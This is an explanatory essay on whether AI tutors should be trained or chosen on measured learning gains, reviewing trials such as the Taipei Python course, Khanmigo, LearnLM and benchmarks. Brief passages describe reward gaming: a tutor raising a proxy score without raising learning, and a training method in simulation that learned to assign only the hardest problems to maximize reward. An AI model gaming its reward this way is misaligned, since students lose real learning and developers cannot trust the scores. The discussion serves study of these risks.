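# Should AI tutors be optimized on measured learning gains?

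## What a learning gain is and how a tutor can be optimized on it

An AI tutor is a program that teaches one student at a time, usually through typed conversation. Most recent ones, such as Khanmigo from the American nonprofit Khan Academy, run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with instructions to ask questions and give hints instead of simply answering. Developers can change a tutor in many ways, such as swapping the model, rewording its instructions, or showing it the student's past mistakes. The obvious way to tell which changes help students learn is to test students before and after they use the tutor, and keep the changes that raise scores most. Whether that is a good policy depends largely on which test developers use and how hard they optimize for its scores.

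### Three ways to state a gain

A learning gain is the rise in a student's test score that teaching or tutoring causes. A student who scores 50% before an hour of tutoring and 58% after it may owe some of those eight points to luck or to having seen the format before. Researchers therefore give a comparison group the same two tests without the tutoring, and subtract that group's gain from the tutored group's. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions modeled on the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. Students took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or some unrelated videos, and then took a second test of matched difficulty. About half took the two tests in the opposite order, so that a harder second test could not hide what they had learned. The AI-tutored students gained about 6 percentage points more than the video watchers,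 or between one and a half and two more correct answers.

Percentage points do not travel well from one test to another, because a six-point rise may be easy to get on one and very hard on the next. Education researchers usually convert the result into an effect size:

effect size = (average score of tutored group − average score of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely students' scores spread around the average. If tutored students average 63%, the comparison group averages 60% and the SD is 20 points, the effect size is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Kraft (2020), a guide to reading effect sizes in education, does a similar conversion for an intensive tutoring program in Chicago high schools, where an effect of 0.23 SD takes a student from the 50th percentile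 to the 59th, or from the 10th to the 15th.

A gain of 0.15 SD is respectable by Kraft's benchmarks, which are based on almost 750 randomized trials of education programs. The median effect in those trials was 0.10 SD. The Center for Global Development reports that Kraft classes effects under 0.05 SD as small and those over 0.20 SD as large. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's older rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so 0.15 SD would fall short of even a small effect. But Cohen took those thresholds from a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates.

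The effect size depends on which standard deviation (SD) is used as the divisor. In the GRE study, students' starting scores had an SD of roughly 20 points, while their gains had an SD of roughly 16. The same 6-point advantage is therefore about 0.30 SD by the first measure and about 0.38 by the second, and both are legitimate effect sizes. Individual gains are also very noisy. Kraft cites an estimate that measurement error makes up 17% of the variation in standardized test scores but 84% of the variation in score gains, because a gain includes the error of both tests. One student's gain is therefore weak evidence about a tutor, but an average over hundreds of students can be much more informative.

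A third way of stating the result is the normalized gain, which the physicist Richard Hake introduced to compare physics classes that started at different levels. It is the share of the available improvement that students achieved:

normalized gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100% − score before)

A class that goes from 40% to 70% correct has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, a normalized gain of 0.5. *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* (Hake, 2001) found no significant correlation between normalized gain and students' starting scores in a survey of 62 introductory physics courses, and used this to justify the measure. But *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) later examined 4,551 students in 89 science and math courses and found that normalized gain favors groups with high starting scores.

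A rise of ten points from 40% is a normalized gain of 0.17, while the same rise from 80% is 0.5. Researchers describing physics courses can report this as a known bias. It matters more to a developer who optimizes a tutor on the average normalized gain, because the measure favors students who start with higher scores. An extra point from a student who started at 80% counts three times as much as one from a student who started at 40%.

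### What "measured" leaves open

Developers who optimize a tutor on measured learning gains still have to choose a test, and a tutor that does well on one kind of test may do badly on another.

Researchers must choose when to test students. An immediate test comes at or soon after the end of the tutoring, and a delayed test comes a week or more later to show what students retained. Kraft advises readers to expect larger effects straight after a program than months or years later. Immediate tests are still common in research on AI tutors, partly because models improve so quickly that a long study may report on tutors nobody uses any more. Northcutt and colleagues give this reason for their own use of immediate tests.

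A developer must also decide whether students can use the tutor during the test. If they can, the score reflects both the student and the tutor, just as a score on an arithmetic test taken with a calculator partly reflects the calculator. An unassisted test, taken without the tutor or any other AI help, comes closer to measuring what most people mean by learning.

The size of the measured effect also depends a lot on the test's content. Suppose a student has worked through 3x + 5 = 20 with a tutor. The test could repeat that equation, which the student could answer from memory. It could use 4x + 7 = 31, which requires near transfer, applying the same method to different numbers. Or it could describe a taxi fare with a fixed charge and a price per mile, which requires farther transfer because the student has to recognize that an equation is needed. Kraft reports that effects on specialized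 tests closely aligned with a program are often two to four times as large as effects on broad state tests.

Finally, the learner may be a simulated student, which is a language model that plays the student's part while developers train or test a tutor. It is cheap and available at any hour, and developers can put the same simulated student through a hundred different lessons, which would be impossible with a real student. To learn what its score means for real students, developers have to compare its results with theirs.

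There is little evidence on the more demanding of these choices. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of language-model tutors. Ten directly measured learning in people, and one of those tested transfer or delayed retention by the survey's strict criterion. Many of the other 78 did not aim to show that anyone had learned, so the count doesn't show that they were poor studies. But a developer looking for a proven long-term target has very little to copy.

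### How a score comes to change a tutor

The most direct route is to train the tutor on the score, usually with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, and a program gives each attempt a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. For a tutor, one attempt is a whole conversation, and the reward can be the student's gain at the end of it. Nobody has to show the model a good lesson or point out which sentence helped, because the algorithm reinforces whatever the model tries that scores well.

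This kind of training needs far more conversations than a classroom could supply, so developers use simulated students. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a fairly small language model as a tutor in this way, with no human-labeled examples. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) uses the normalized gain itself as the reward, apart from some deductions and penalties. Its simulated student is an existing language model that stays fixed throughout. The student attempts a math problem 16 times, talks with the tutor about a similar problem for up to 22 turns, and then attempts the first problem another 16 times. If it succeeds 4 times before the conversation and 10 times after, its success rate rises from 25% to 62.5%, which is a normalized gain of 0.5. *StudentSim* (2026) applies the idea to chess, where the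 reward comes from a simulator trained to behave like real students.

Reinforcement learning can involve real students when the decision is narrower. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to choose the difficulty of each student's next programming exercise, without changing the chatbot. This raised scores on an unassisted final exam by 0.15 SD.

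A developer can also skip the training and choose among finished versions by experiment. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Khan Academy does this with Khanmigo. For one or two weeks, the platform randomly sends some conversations to the current version and some to a changed one. In practice exercises, the main measure is "next-item correctness", which is how often students who have had help from Khanmigo get the next question in the exercise right without asking for help again. Students take no pre-test, but because the platform assigns versions at random, the developers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the versions themselves.

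One such change gave the tutor a record of the student's mastery of prerequisite skills, with instructions to review the weak ones and provide a worked example. Next-item correctness rose by 2.74%, with a margin of error of ±2.46. Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments in five months and reports a cumulative improvement of 10%. With margins that wide, a developer who keeps the winning versions will keep some that did well only by chance. Most of the experiments also can't measure long-term effects, because they randomize conversations rather than students. The same student may use both versions in a week, and a later exam could not separate their effects.

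Northcutt and colleagues ranked a dozen AI tutors by their students' gains. Anyone building a tutoring service could use that ranking to pick a model, which is the same kind of choice on a larger scale. The researchers also instructed the tutors to maximize the student's learning as measured by a later test.

The slowest way to optimize tutors on learning gains is through purchasing. Schools and governments buy tutors, and if they buy on published results, companies have a reason to produce whatever results sell. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported in June that six firms had won places in the British government's plan to bring AI tutors into schools. In the United States, according to an article in Kappan, an education magazine, federal law links some school funding to practices backed by research evidence. Buyers probably put little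 pressure on companies so far, because they can seldom check the results they read. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a pilot backed by England's Department for Education found most of the claims firms made for their products "impossible to substantiate". If buyers did begin to compare effect sizes, a company could raise its own without changing the product, by testing students immediately after they use it and on exactly what it drills.

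The tests in these projects differ on almost every choice described above:

| Project | Who takes the test | When | Tutor's help | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Paid adults, mostly aged 18 to 24 | Right after one hour of tutoring | None | New questions on the same skills |
| Udeshi and colleagues | Khan Academy users | Next question, same session | None on that question | New question on the same skill |
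| Chung and colleagues | High school students in Taipei | End of a five-month course | None | Written final exam |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Simulated student | Right after the conversation | Tutor's words still in view | The problem just tutored |
| Macina and colleagues | Simulated student | Right after the conversation | Tutor's words hidden | A variant of the tutored problem |

### Why a good measure can make a poor target

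Each of these tests is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome they want. Parents and schools want something like a student who can still use algebra next year. Nobody can observe that today, so they have to rely on a test instead.

A teacher gives a class 400 French words to learn, then quizzes the students on 20 drawn at random. A student who gets 16 right probably knows about 320 of the 400. But if the teacher's bonus depends on the quiz, and the teacher knows which 20 words are on it, a week of drilling those words could bring every student to 20 out of 20, including some who know hardly any of the other 380. The same quiz is a good guide to vocabulary only when nobody can raise the scores without teaching the list as a whole.

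Social scientists call this general tendency Campbell's law. Adak and colleagues see the same danger for AI tutors, since a tutor can improve on a measure without improving learning once that measure becomes a training target. This is not inevitable. If the teacher in the example does not know which words will be on the quiz, the only dependable way to raise the score is to teach the whole list, and the quiz stays informative even with a bonus attached. Northcutt and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping the final test from the tutors and forbidding them to speculate about its contents.

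The risk of shortcuts also depends on how the tutor is optimized. A developer who compares two versions for two weeks can only pick up a shortcut that one of them already contains. Reinforcement learning tries a huge number of small changes in behavior and strengthens any that raise the measured gain, so it is much more likely to find a shortcut if there is one.

People who build and study tutors disagree about how to use measured learning gains. Some would optimize tutors on them, because a gain is at least evidence about students, while a well-written explanation may teach nobody anything. Others would reward good teaching practice, such as getting the student to explain a step before moving on, and expect learning to follow. A more cautious group would have developers measure and publish gains but keep them out of training and selection, so that the scores remain a useful measure of learning.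 Others would optimize on later and broader outcomes, such as a delayed test or performance in the next course, and accept that these results are slow and expensive to collect.

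## The case for optimizing tutors on measured gains

The simplest argument for optimizing tutors on learning gains is that developers will optimize them on something. A company with two versions of a tutor has to decide which one to keep. If it does not compare how much students learned, it will probably compare whatever its servers already record, such as user ratings, time spent in conversation, or the number of problems solved with the tutor's help. Learning gains can be a better target than these measures even if they are flawed.

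*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where learning was hard to observe. Dutch high school students using a commercial tutor often skipped the exercises after talking to it, so they left no score. The researchers had a language model mark each conversation on 14 features of good tutoring, such as whether the student showed understanding. They then trained a program to use those marks to choose the tutor's instructions from 20 sets. In a live test with 359 students, one of the main measures was the share of conversations that led to an exercise, which shows only that students started one. That share was 19.1% when the program used its preferred instructions, 19.6% with the company's existing ones, and 28.1% when the program varied its choices, though this last improvement was not statistically significant.

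### What students feel they have learned

Student ratings are easy to collect, but using them to judge a tutor assumes that students know whether a lesson taught them anything. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split the students into two groups for two class meetings. In the first, on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other worked on the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second, on fluids. Both methods used identical slides, handouts and solutions, so the only real difference was whether students tried each problem before seeing how to solve it.

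At the end of each class, the students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test. The instructors had not seen the test, and its author had not seen the slides. Across 149 students, the active classes produced test scores 0.46 SD higher than the lectures, but ratings of learning 0.56 SD lower. A department that chose between the methods by student ratings would have kept the lectures, even though students scored lower on the test after them.

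Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to effort. Students take struggling with a problem as a sign that they are not learning, while a fluent explanation is easy to follow and makes them feel that they have understood. Many AI tutors hold back the answer and ask questions, and optimizing such a tutor on student ratings would probably make it explain more and ask less.

*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern in a survey, where 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But students do not always misjudge in this way. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized crossover trial, medical students felt they learned more from the active sessions. Its authors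 suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. If so, ratings are least reliable for beginners, who most need a tutor.

The Harvard result also comes from two classes and an immediate test, and over a semester students may come to value active teaching. But ratings collected after a whole course have problems too. The economists Scott Carrell and James West found that at the US Air Force Academy, professors with better student evaluations tended to have students who did worse in later courses.

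### Success with the tutor's help

An experiment at a large high school in Turkey shows that the share of practice problems students get right can be a badly misleading target, even though it looks more objective than a rating. In fall 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave some students access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, during math review sessions (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). The experiment took place in about fifty classrooms in grades 9 to 11, with four sessions of 90 minutes each, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students first solved practice problems with whatever help their group had, then took an exam without it.

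Nearly 1,000 students took part, in three groups. The control group had the textbook and their notes. A second group also had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had "GPT Tutor", with instructions designed to protect learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives these results relative to the control group:

| Group | Practice problems, with help | Exam, without help |
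|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely removed |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own. A developer comparing practice scores would have picked the better of the two tutors, since GPT Tutor came out ahead on both measures. But a school relying on those scores would have believed that GPT Base was much better than a textbook, when its students ended up knowing less. The school would also have greatly overestimated GPT Tutor, whose students more than doubled their practice scores without a matching advantage on the exam.

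This result comes from an old model, and a tutor built in 2026 may not lower exam scores by the same 17%. But better models may not solve the underlying problem. A more capable model gives correct solutions more often, which raises practice scores further and makes copying more attractive. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning effects between model versions, but the versions it discusses are ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, so it has little bearing on current systems. Developers can measure learning by testing students without the tutor, whichever model it uses.

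### Engagement and the Taipei trial

Engagement is harder to dismiss as a target, because students can't learn from a tutor they don't use. The largest success so far for reinforcement learning in AI tutoring is the five-month Python course in Taipei that Chung and colleagues studied. It seems to have worked mainly by keeping students practicing for longer.

Every student in the trial had the same recorded lectures and chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers. Each of the ten modules had 40 practice problems at four levels of difficulty, and homework usually required 15 of them. Students had to solve each problem before moving to the next. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem for the other half.

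To choose well, the algorithm needs an estimate of what the student knows. Older systems estimate this from right and wrong answers, but here every student eventually got each problem right, and hardly anyone did so on the first try. Chung and colleagues therefore counted attempts. Since some students resubmit their code after every small edit, the researchers used a language model to count only submissions that changed the program's logic. These "meaningful attempts" explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw count.

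The algorithm then treats learning as a fall in the number of attempts a student needs for a standard problem. It assumes that this number starts high and drops toward a personal floor:

new effort = floor + (old effort − floor) × exp(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

Difficulty runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, so the formula assumes that students learn more from harder problems. The starting effort, the floor and the speed differ between students, and nobody can observe them directly. The algorithm keeps a list of possible combinations of these values, taken from earlier students, and gives each one a probability. If a student needs six attempts, combinations that predicted about six become more probable and those that predicted two less so. The initial probabilities depend partly on the student's behavior in earlier modules, including the quality of their questions to the chatbot.

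The algorithm maximizes the match between the difficulty of the problem and the student's estimated progress. Suppose a student needs four attempts at the start and will eventually need one, a gap of three. The reward is highest for easy problems while more than 60% of the gap remains, for medium ones down to 40%, for hard ones down to 20%, and for very hard ones after that. A perfect match earns 1 point, and each level of mismatch subtracts a quarter of a point. For a slow learner with a speed of 0.2, the remaining gap after one, two and three easy problems is 79%, 62% and 49%, so the fourth problem should be medium. A fast learner with a speed of 0.5 has 55% of the gap left after one easy problem, so the second should be medium.

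The researchers set these thresholds by hand, using data from a pilot course. They wanted to keep students in the zone of proximal development, where problems are challenging but still within reach. They considered rewarding mastery itself but thought this would ignore whether students stayed engaged.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,047 students from ten high schools to the two sequences and analyzed 770 of them. Following a preregistered plan, they excluded 94 students who did not take the final exam and 29 who cheated in one classroom after a misunderstanding about the rules. They also excluded 154 seniors on a faster schedule, because delays meant the algorithm ran for only about half of their course. The two groups lost almost equal shares of students, 26.7% with the fixed sequence and 26.2% with the adaptive one, so the losses probably did not create the difference in scores.

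The final exam was a two-hour handwritten paper with no devices allowed. Students predicted the output of short programs and wrote some of their own. The adaptive group's advantage of 0.15 SD had a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Including the seniors reduces the effect to about 0.12 SD, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. Beginners appeared to gain the most, at 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

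Both groups completed nearly the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent longer on them. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, reports a difference of about three minutes per problem, or about an hour of practice per module compared with half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues write that the gain required no extra instruction time, which is true of the lectures, but the adaptive group spent roughly twice as long practicing. In a statistical analysis, the extra time accounts for essentially the whole difference in exam scores. This is suggestive at best, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to spend more time, and they calculate that a moderate hidden link between time and scores would erase the result.

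More use does not reliably bring more learning, so developers who optimize on time spent would still need an exam. In a trial of a literacy platform in US elementary schools, human tutors who encouraged children to use the software raised usage without raising achievement. A developer could also raise the time spent per problem by making the problems confusing. In Taipei the extra time was probably productive, since exam scores rose with it.

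### Is 0.15 SD really six to nine months of schooling?

Chung and colleagues describe their result as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates", which would be remarkable for reordering homework problems in a five-month course. The figure comes from a World Bank framework for converting test results into years of school, in which students in high-performing countries gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD per year. At those rates, a gain of 0.15 SD takes six to nine months. The researchers were cautious within this framework, since its slower rate for other countries would have produced a longer period.

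However, the yearly rate describes skills that students have been building for many years, so one more year improves their scores only a little relative to the spread among students. Beginners in a new subject improve much faster. On the Taipei exam, students with the fixed sequence averaged about 32 points out of 100, and the adaptive sequence added 3.6. If the fixed-sequence students learned all 32 points' worth of material during the five-month course, 3.6 points equals about two and a half weeks of the course. If they already knew enough to score 16 before they started, it equals about five weeks. The students took no equivalent exam beforehand, so neither figure is an estimate of the true effect, but both are far below nine months.

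Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". Even without the conversion, 0.15 SD is a good result by Kraft's benchmarks. It is uncertain how far the result would carry over to other students, because those in Taipei had volunteered for an optional course that could help their college applications.

### What the Khanmigo trial measured

A company can also cite the number of students who have tried its tutor as evidence of success. By that measure, Khanmigo did very well in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where 96% of the students whose messages researchers could examine had written to it at least once. But *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) also draws on test scores and detailed logs, which are much less favorable.

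Their trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools. Students who were behind in math already attended small remedial classes, scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these classes on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available in a chat window. The other grades continued their usual classes, which in most schools included some other practice software. The trial therefore compares the combination of Khan Academy and Khanmigo with what schools normally do. The researchers measured learning with a standardized math test that the district gives to all students each term.

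Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. The extra gain over a school year averaged about 0.06 SD. It was 0.02 SD in the first year and about 0.08 SD in the second, when students practiced more. Many students left the remedial classes as their scores improved, which dilutes the average. Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.14 SD for a student who took part for the whole second year, assuming the program did nothing for students after they left.

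Message records from the second year suggest that Khanmigo had little to do with this. The median student messaged it on a third of the days they practiced and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. After Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, the researchers detected no change in how often students used it.

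The gains also look much like those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low calculate a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of the platform without Khanmigo estimated 0.0047 SD per hour on average, and 0.0086 in classrooms where students mastered skills most efficiently. Students in the trial who mastered more skills per week had higher scores at the end of term, but chatting more with the tutor was not associated with higher scores after controlling for the number of skills mastered. The ordinary exercises are therefore enough to explain the gain, though this doesn't prove that the tutor was useless, because students chose for themselves how much to chat.

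A count of users would have shown almost none of this. The test scores would also have misled people without the logs and the comparison with ordinary practice, since a school district could easily have credited the AI tutor with the whole 0.08 SD. To measure Khanmigo's own contribution, researchers would need to give two groups the same exercises but only one group the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low mention a small experiment of this kind, in a single class in the same district. AI help improved students' accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain. Next-question accuracy is close to the measure Khan Academy uses to choose between versions of Khanmigo, so a developer who relies on it would do well to check it against a later test.

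### Judging a tutor by its exam results

One could fairly object that the Taipei trial supports rewarding a sound theory of teaching but provides no evidence about rewarding learning gains. The algorithm maximized the fit between the problems and a model of the student's progress. It was not trained on exam scores, which the researchers used only afterward to see whether this had worked.

This is correct about training. The researchers in Turkey and Tennessee did not train a tutor on gains either. These trials support the other kind of optimization, in which developers or schools choose among finished tutors by how much students learn. A school system that adopted the adaptive sequence because of the Taipei results would be doing this.

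It would also have been very hard to train the algorithm on the exam. Each student took it once, after the algorithm had chosen about 150 problems over five months, and no one can tell from a single score which of those choices helped. A developer who wants to reward gains directly needs results much sooner, which simulated students can provide. Otherwise the developer has to reward a quicker substitute measure and needs a way to check whether it tracks actual learning.

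Chung and colleagues could not have answered that question from the Taipei reward alone. In computer simulations before the main trial, they gave the same reward to a different, widely used training method, and it learned to assign the hardest problems every time. The formulas show why. For the slow learner described above, a module of 15 very hard problems matches the recommended difficulty from the third problem onward, because the model assumes that hard problems teach quickly. Under the matching rule alone, this module earns about 92% of the maximum reward. A real beginner might have given up. The researchers noticed the flaw and added a penalty for starting too hard, but a less obvious flaw could have gone unnoticed until students sat an exam.

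The reward is also a poor guide to the size of an improvement. In the simulations, the adaptive algorithm earned 94% of the maximum reward and a fixed sequence earned 58%. On the real exam, the difference between them was 3.6 points out of 100.

Developers can also use exam results to test beliefs about teaching that they might otherwise build into a tutor unchecked. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned each student's chatbot one of three teaching styles. The chatbot either asked students to explain their reasoning, offered structured repetition with immediate feedback, or acted as a fellow learner. They found no significant differences in exam scores or engagement. However, the margins of error were around 0.16 SD, so one style could have been better than another by as much as the adaptive sequence was better than the fixed one.

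## The case for rewarding good teaching practice instead

Developers may wait months for exam results, but they can score a tutor's reply as soon as it appears. Many researchers therefore want to train and judge tutors on how they teach. They think a good tutor lets the student try first, finds the actual mistake, asks questions before explaining, and gives less help as the student improves.

The researchers expect these habits to lead to learning because decades of work on human and computer tutoring support them. Northcutt and colleagues, for instance, cite evidence that computer tutors can teach more when they get students to explain their reasoning. In the Harvard physics experiment, students also learned more when they tried problems before seeing the solutions.

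Scoring each reply also avoids having to work out which of a tutor's many choices affected an exam score. If the tutor gives away an answer in its third reply, a grader can mark down only that reply.

### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric lists things a good tutor does and gives a rule for marking each one. One item in *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) scores the tutor's reply to a student's mistake. The tutor gets 0 for giving the answer or pointing out the error directly, and 1 for asking the student to explain their thinking or prompting them to think again. If a student writes that −3 − (−5) = −8, a tutor who replies "Subtracting a negative means adding, so it's 2" gets 0, and one who replies "How did you get −8?" gets 1.

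Real replies can be harder to mark. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a school trial in which LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for tutoring, drafted this reply: "Still not quite there. Think carefully about subtracting a negative." Two careful graders could easily disagree about its score, because the first sentence points out the error, which earns 0, and the second prompts the student to think again, which earns 1.

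Most rubrics have several items. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) describes a competition to build programs that grade tutors' replies to math mistakes. Human annotators had already marked "yes", "to some extent" or "no" for whether each reply recognized the mistake, located it, offered guidance and made the next step clear. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) adds up marks like these for 2,444 replies to compare models with human tutors. A total is convenient, but it doesn't show which of the four things a tutor does badly.

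Experts can also compare two pieces of teaching and pick the better one. In a second study, Northcutt and colleagues had 51 expert tutors compare AI-written lesson plans in pairs, 2,028 times in all. A standard formula turns these choices into a score for each AI tutor:

chance that experts prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, experts should prefer A's plan about 73% of the time.

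Training needs far more judgments than experts can supply, so developers automate them. They can have a language model grade each reply against the rubric, or train a separate scoring model on examples. For *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model to tell expert teachers' replies from novices'. It scores replies that guide the student higher than replies that give away the answer. Developers can use such a score to compare tutors or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

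The easiest method is to write the teaching practice into the tutor's instructions, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT's study mode. In the school trial, Eedi instructed LearnLM to keep messages short, ask one question at a time, address the student's specific misconception and never give the answer.

### Knowing when to help

"Never give the answer" is too simple a rule, because a student who is completely stuck may need to see a step worked out. *TutorBench* (2025) addresses this with separate marking criteria for each conversation. No leading model scored above 56% on it in 2025.

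*TutorMoments* (2026), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, focuses on a tutor's decision to help or hold back. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues had experienced math teachers read transcripts of real one-to-one lessons with American students in grades 2 to 7. The teachers picked out moments when the tutor should have made the work more accessible or demanded more of the student. An AI tutor takes over at each of these moments and writes three replies, with another model playing the student. A model then describes what the tutor did, and the researchers compare that description with what the teachers thought was needed.

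They tested each AI tutor twice on 520 moments, half of each kind, once with plain instructions and once with detailed ones. The plain instructions only asked the tutor to use what it knew about great tutoring. The detailed ones explained when to support a student, when to push, and the danger of helping too much. A tutor failed a moment if it did too much of the student's work, even if it otherwise made the right choice.

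| Tutor | Supported when needed: plain | Supported when needed: detailed | Pushed when ready: plain | Pushed when ready: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 86% | 21% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 90% | 22% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 77% | 5% | 53% |
| Human tutors in the transcripts | 46% | – | 18% | – |

By default, the models helped too much and rarely challenged students who were ready for more. More detailed instructions changed this a great deal, without any retraining. But those instructions also described what the benchmark rewards, so some of the improvement may come from telling the models what would score well. With the detailed instructions, the models asked students to justify their answers 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors did. They used other ways to challenge a student, such as setting a harder problem, much less. Zhang and colleagues have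 not yet tested whether tutors with higher scores teach real students more.

### LearnLM in British classrooms

The Google and Eedi trial did measure what students could do afterward. Eedi is an online math platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use. In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 from five of these schools took part. The researchers randomly assigned 91 to receive a pre-written hint whenever they got the first question of a short unit wrong. The other 74 got a chat with a tutor instead.

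For those 74 students, the platform randomly chose at the start of each session whether a human tutor would write the messages alone or LearnLM would draft them. Seventeen qualified teachers tutored in both kinds of session. In the LearnLM sessions, they read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. They sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later check found only five factual errors.

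Immediately after getting help, students tried the same question again. They got it right 93.0% of the time with LearnLM, 91.2% with a human tutor and 65.4% with a hint. This is weak evidence of learning, since they had just been discussing that question. A better test was the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the previous one:

| Help in the previous unit | Correct on the next topic | 95% interval |
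|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 56.2% | 54.2% to 58.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 60.7% | 55.8% to 65.4% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 66.2% | 61.1% to 71.2% |
| None needed | 69.0% | 67.9% to 70.1% |

Supervised LearnLM beat human tutors alone by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The LearnLM team estimated a 93.6% probability that it was really better. The 704 sessions compared came from at most 74 students, so they provide less information than sessions with 704 different students would. Students also answered the new question on the same day, so the result is little evidence of what they remembered later. The advantage over pre-written hints is much more certain, at 10.1 points with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4.

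The trial's bigger limitation as support for rewarding good teaching is that no group chatted with an ordinary Gemini model that lacked the tutoring training and the teaching instructions. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the training and instructions made LearnLM effective, or whether any capable model would have done as well with an expert checking its messages.

The teachers' edits also show how good practice can go wrong. Of the drafts they changed, 44.3% needed a different pace, usually because the student had found the answer and wanted to move on. In one case, LearnLM told a student that the answer was correct and asked why. The teacher, who was watching the conversation, deleted the question and explained the step instead. A rubric that rewards asking over telling would score LearnLM's draft above the teacher's version. Neither the rubric nor the edit shows which version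 would have taught that student more.

An experiment with Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors, offers more direct evidence that better practice helps. *Research Notes*, a summary from Stanford University, reports that researchers randomly assigned 1,000 elementary school students to tutors with or without the tool. Tutors who had it were 10 percentage points more likely to prompt students to explain their thinking, and their students were 4 points more likely to master a topic. Students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained the most, up to 9 points. The Stanford researchers think the better teaching probably caused the better results. This is plausible, but the tool may also have helped in other ways, such as giving tutors clearer explanations to send.

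### How often researchers check for learning

If good practice reliably produced learning, developers could score the practice and skip the test. Few studies have checked. Adak and colleagues sorted their 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners that each could support:

| Evidence at least this strong | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Quality of the teaching | 76 |
| What students did next, or results on a task | 27 |
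| Learning measured in people | 10 |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

For 49 of the studies, the strongest evidence available was the quality of the teaching. Researchers in this field thus routinely judge tutors by how well they appear to teach, without finding out whether anyone learned. Even among the 62 studies that gave their tutor a definite teaching strategy, which are the most likely to be about effective tutoring, only 10 measured learning in people.

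Adak and colleagues warn that the percentages are "not failure rates", since many of the studies did not aim to show learning. They rank studies by the strength of their claims, not the quality of the research, so a careful study of teaching quality can be better research than a sloppy study of learning.

The exact numbers also depend on which studies the survey included and how it classified their results. The Eedi trial is not among the 88 studies, and Adak and colleagues classify the Tutor CoPilot experiment as evidence about task results, one level below learning. Counting both as evidence about learning would raise the number of studies at that level from ten to twelve, which would hardly change the overall finding.

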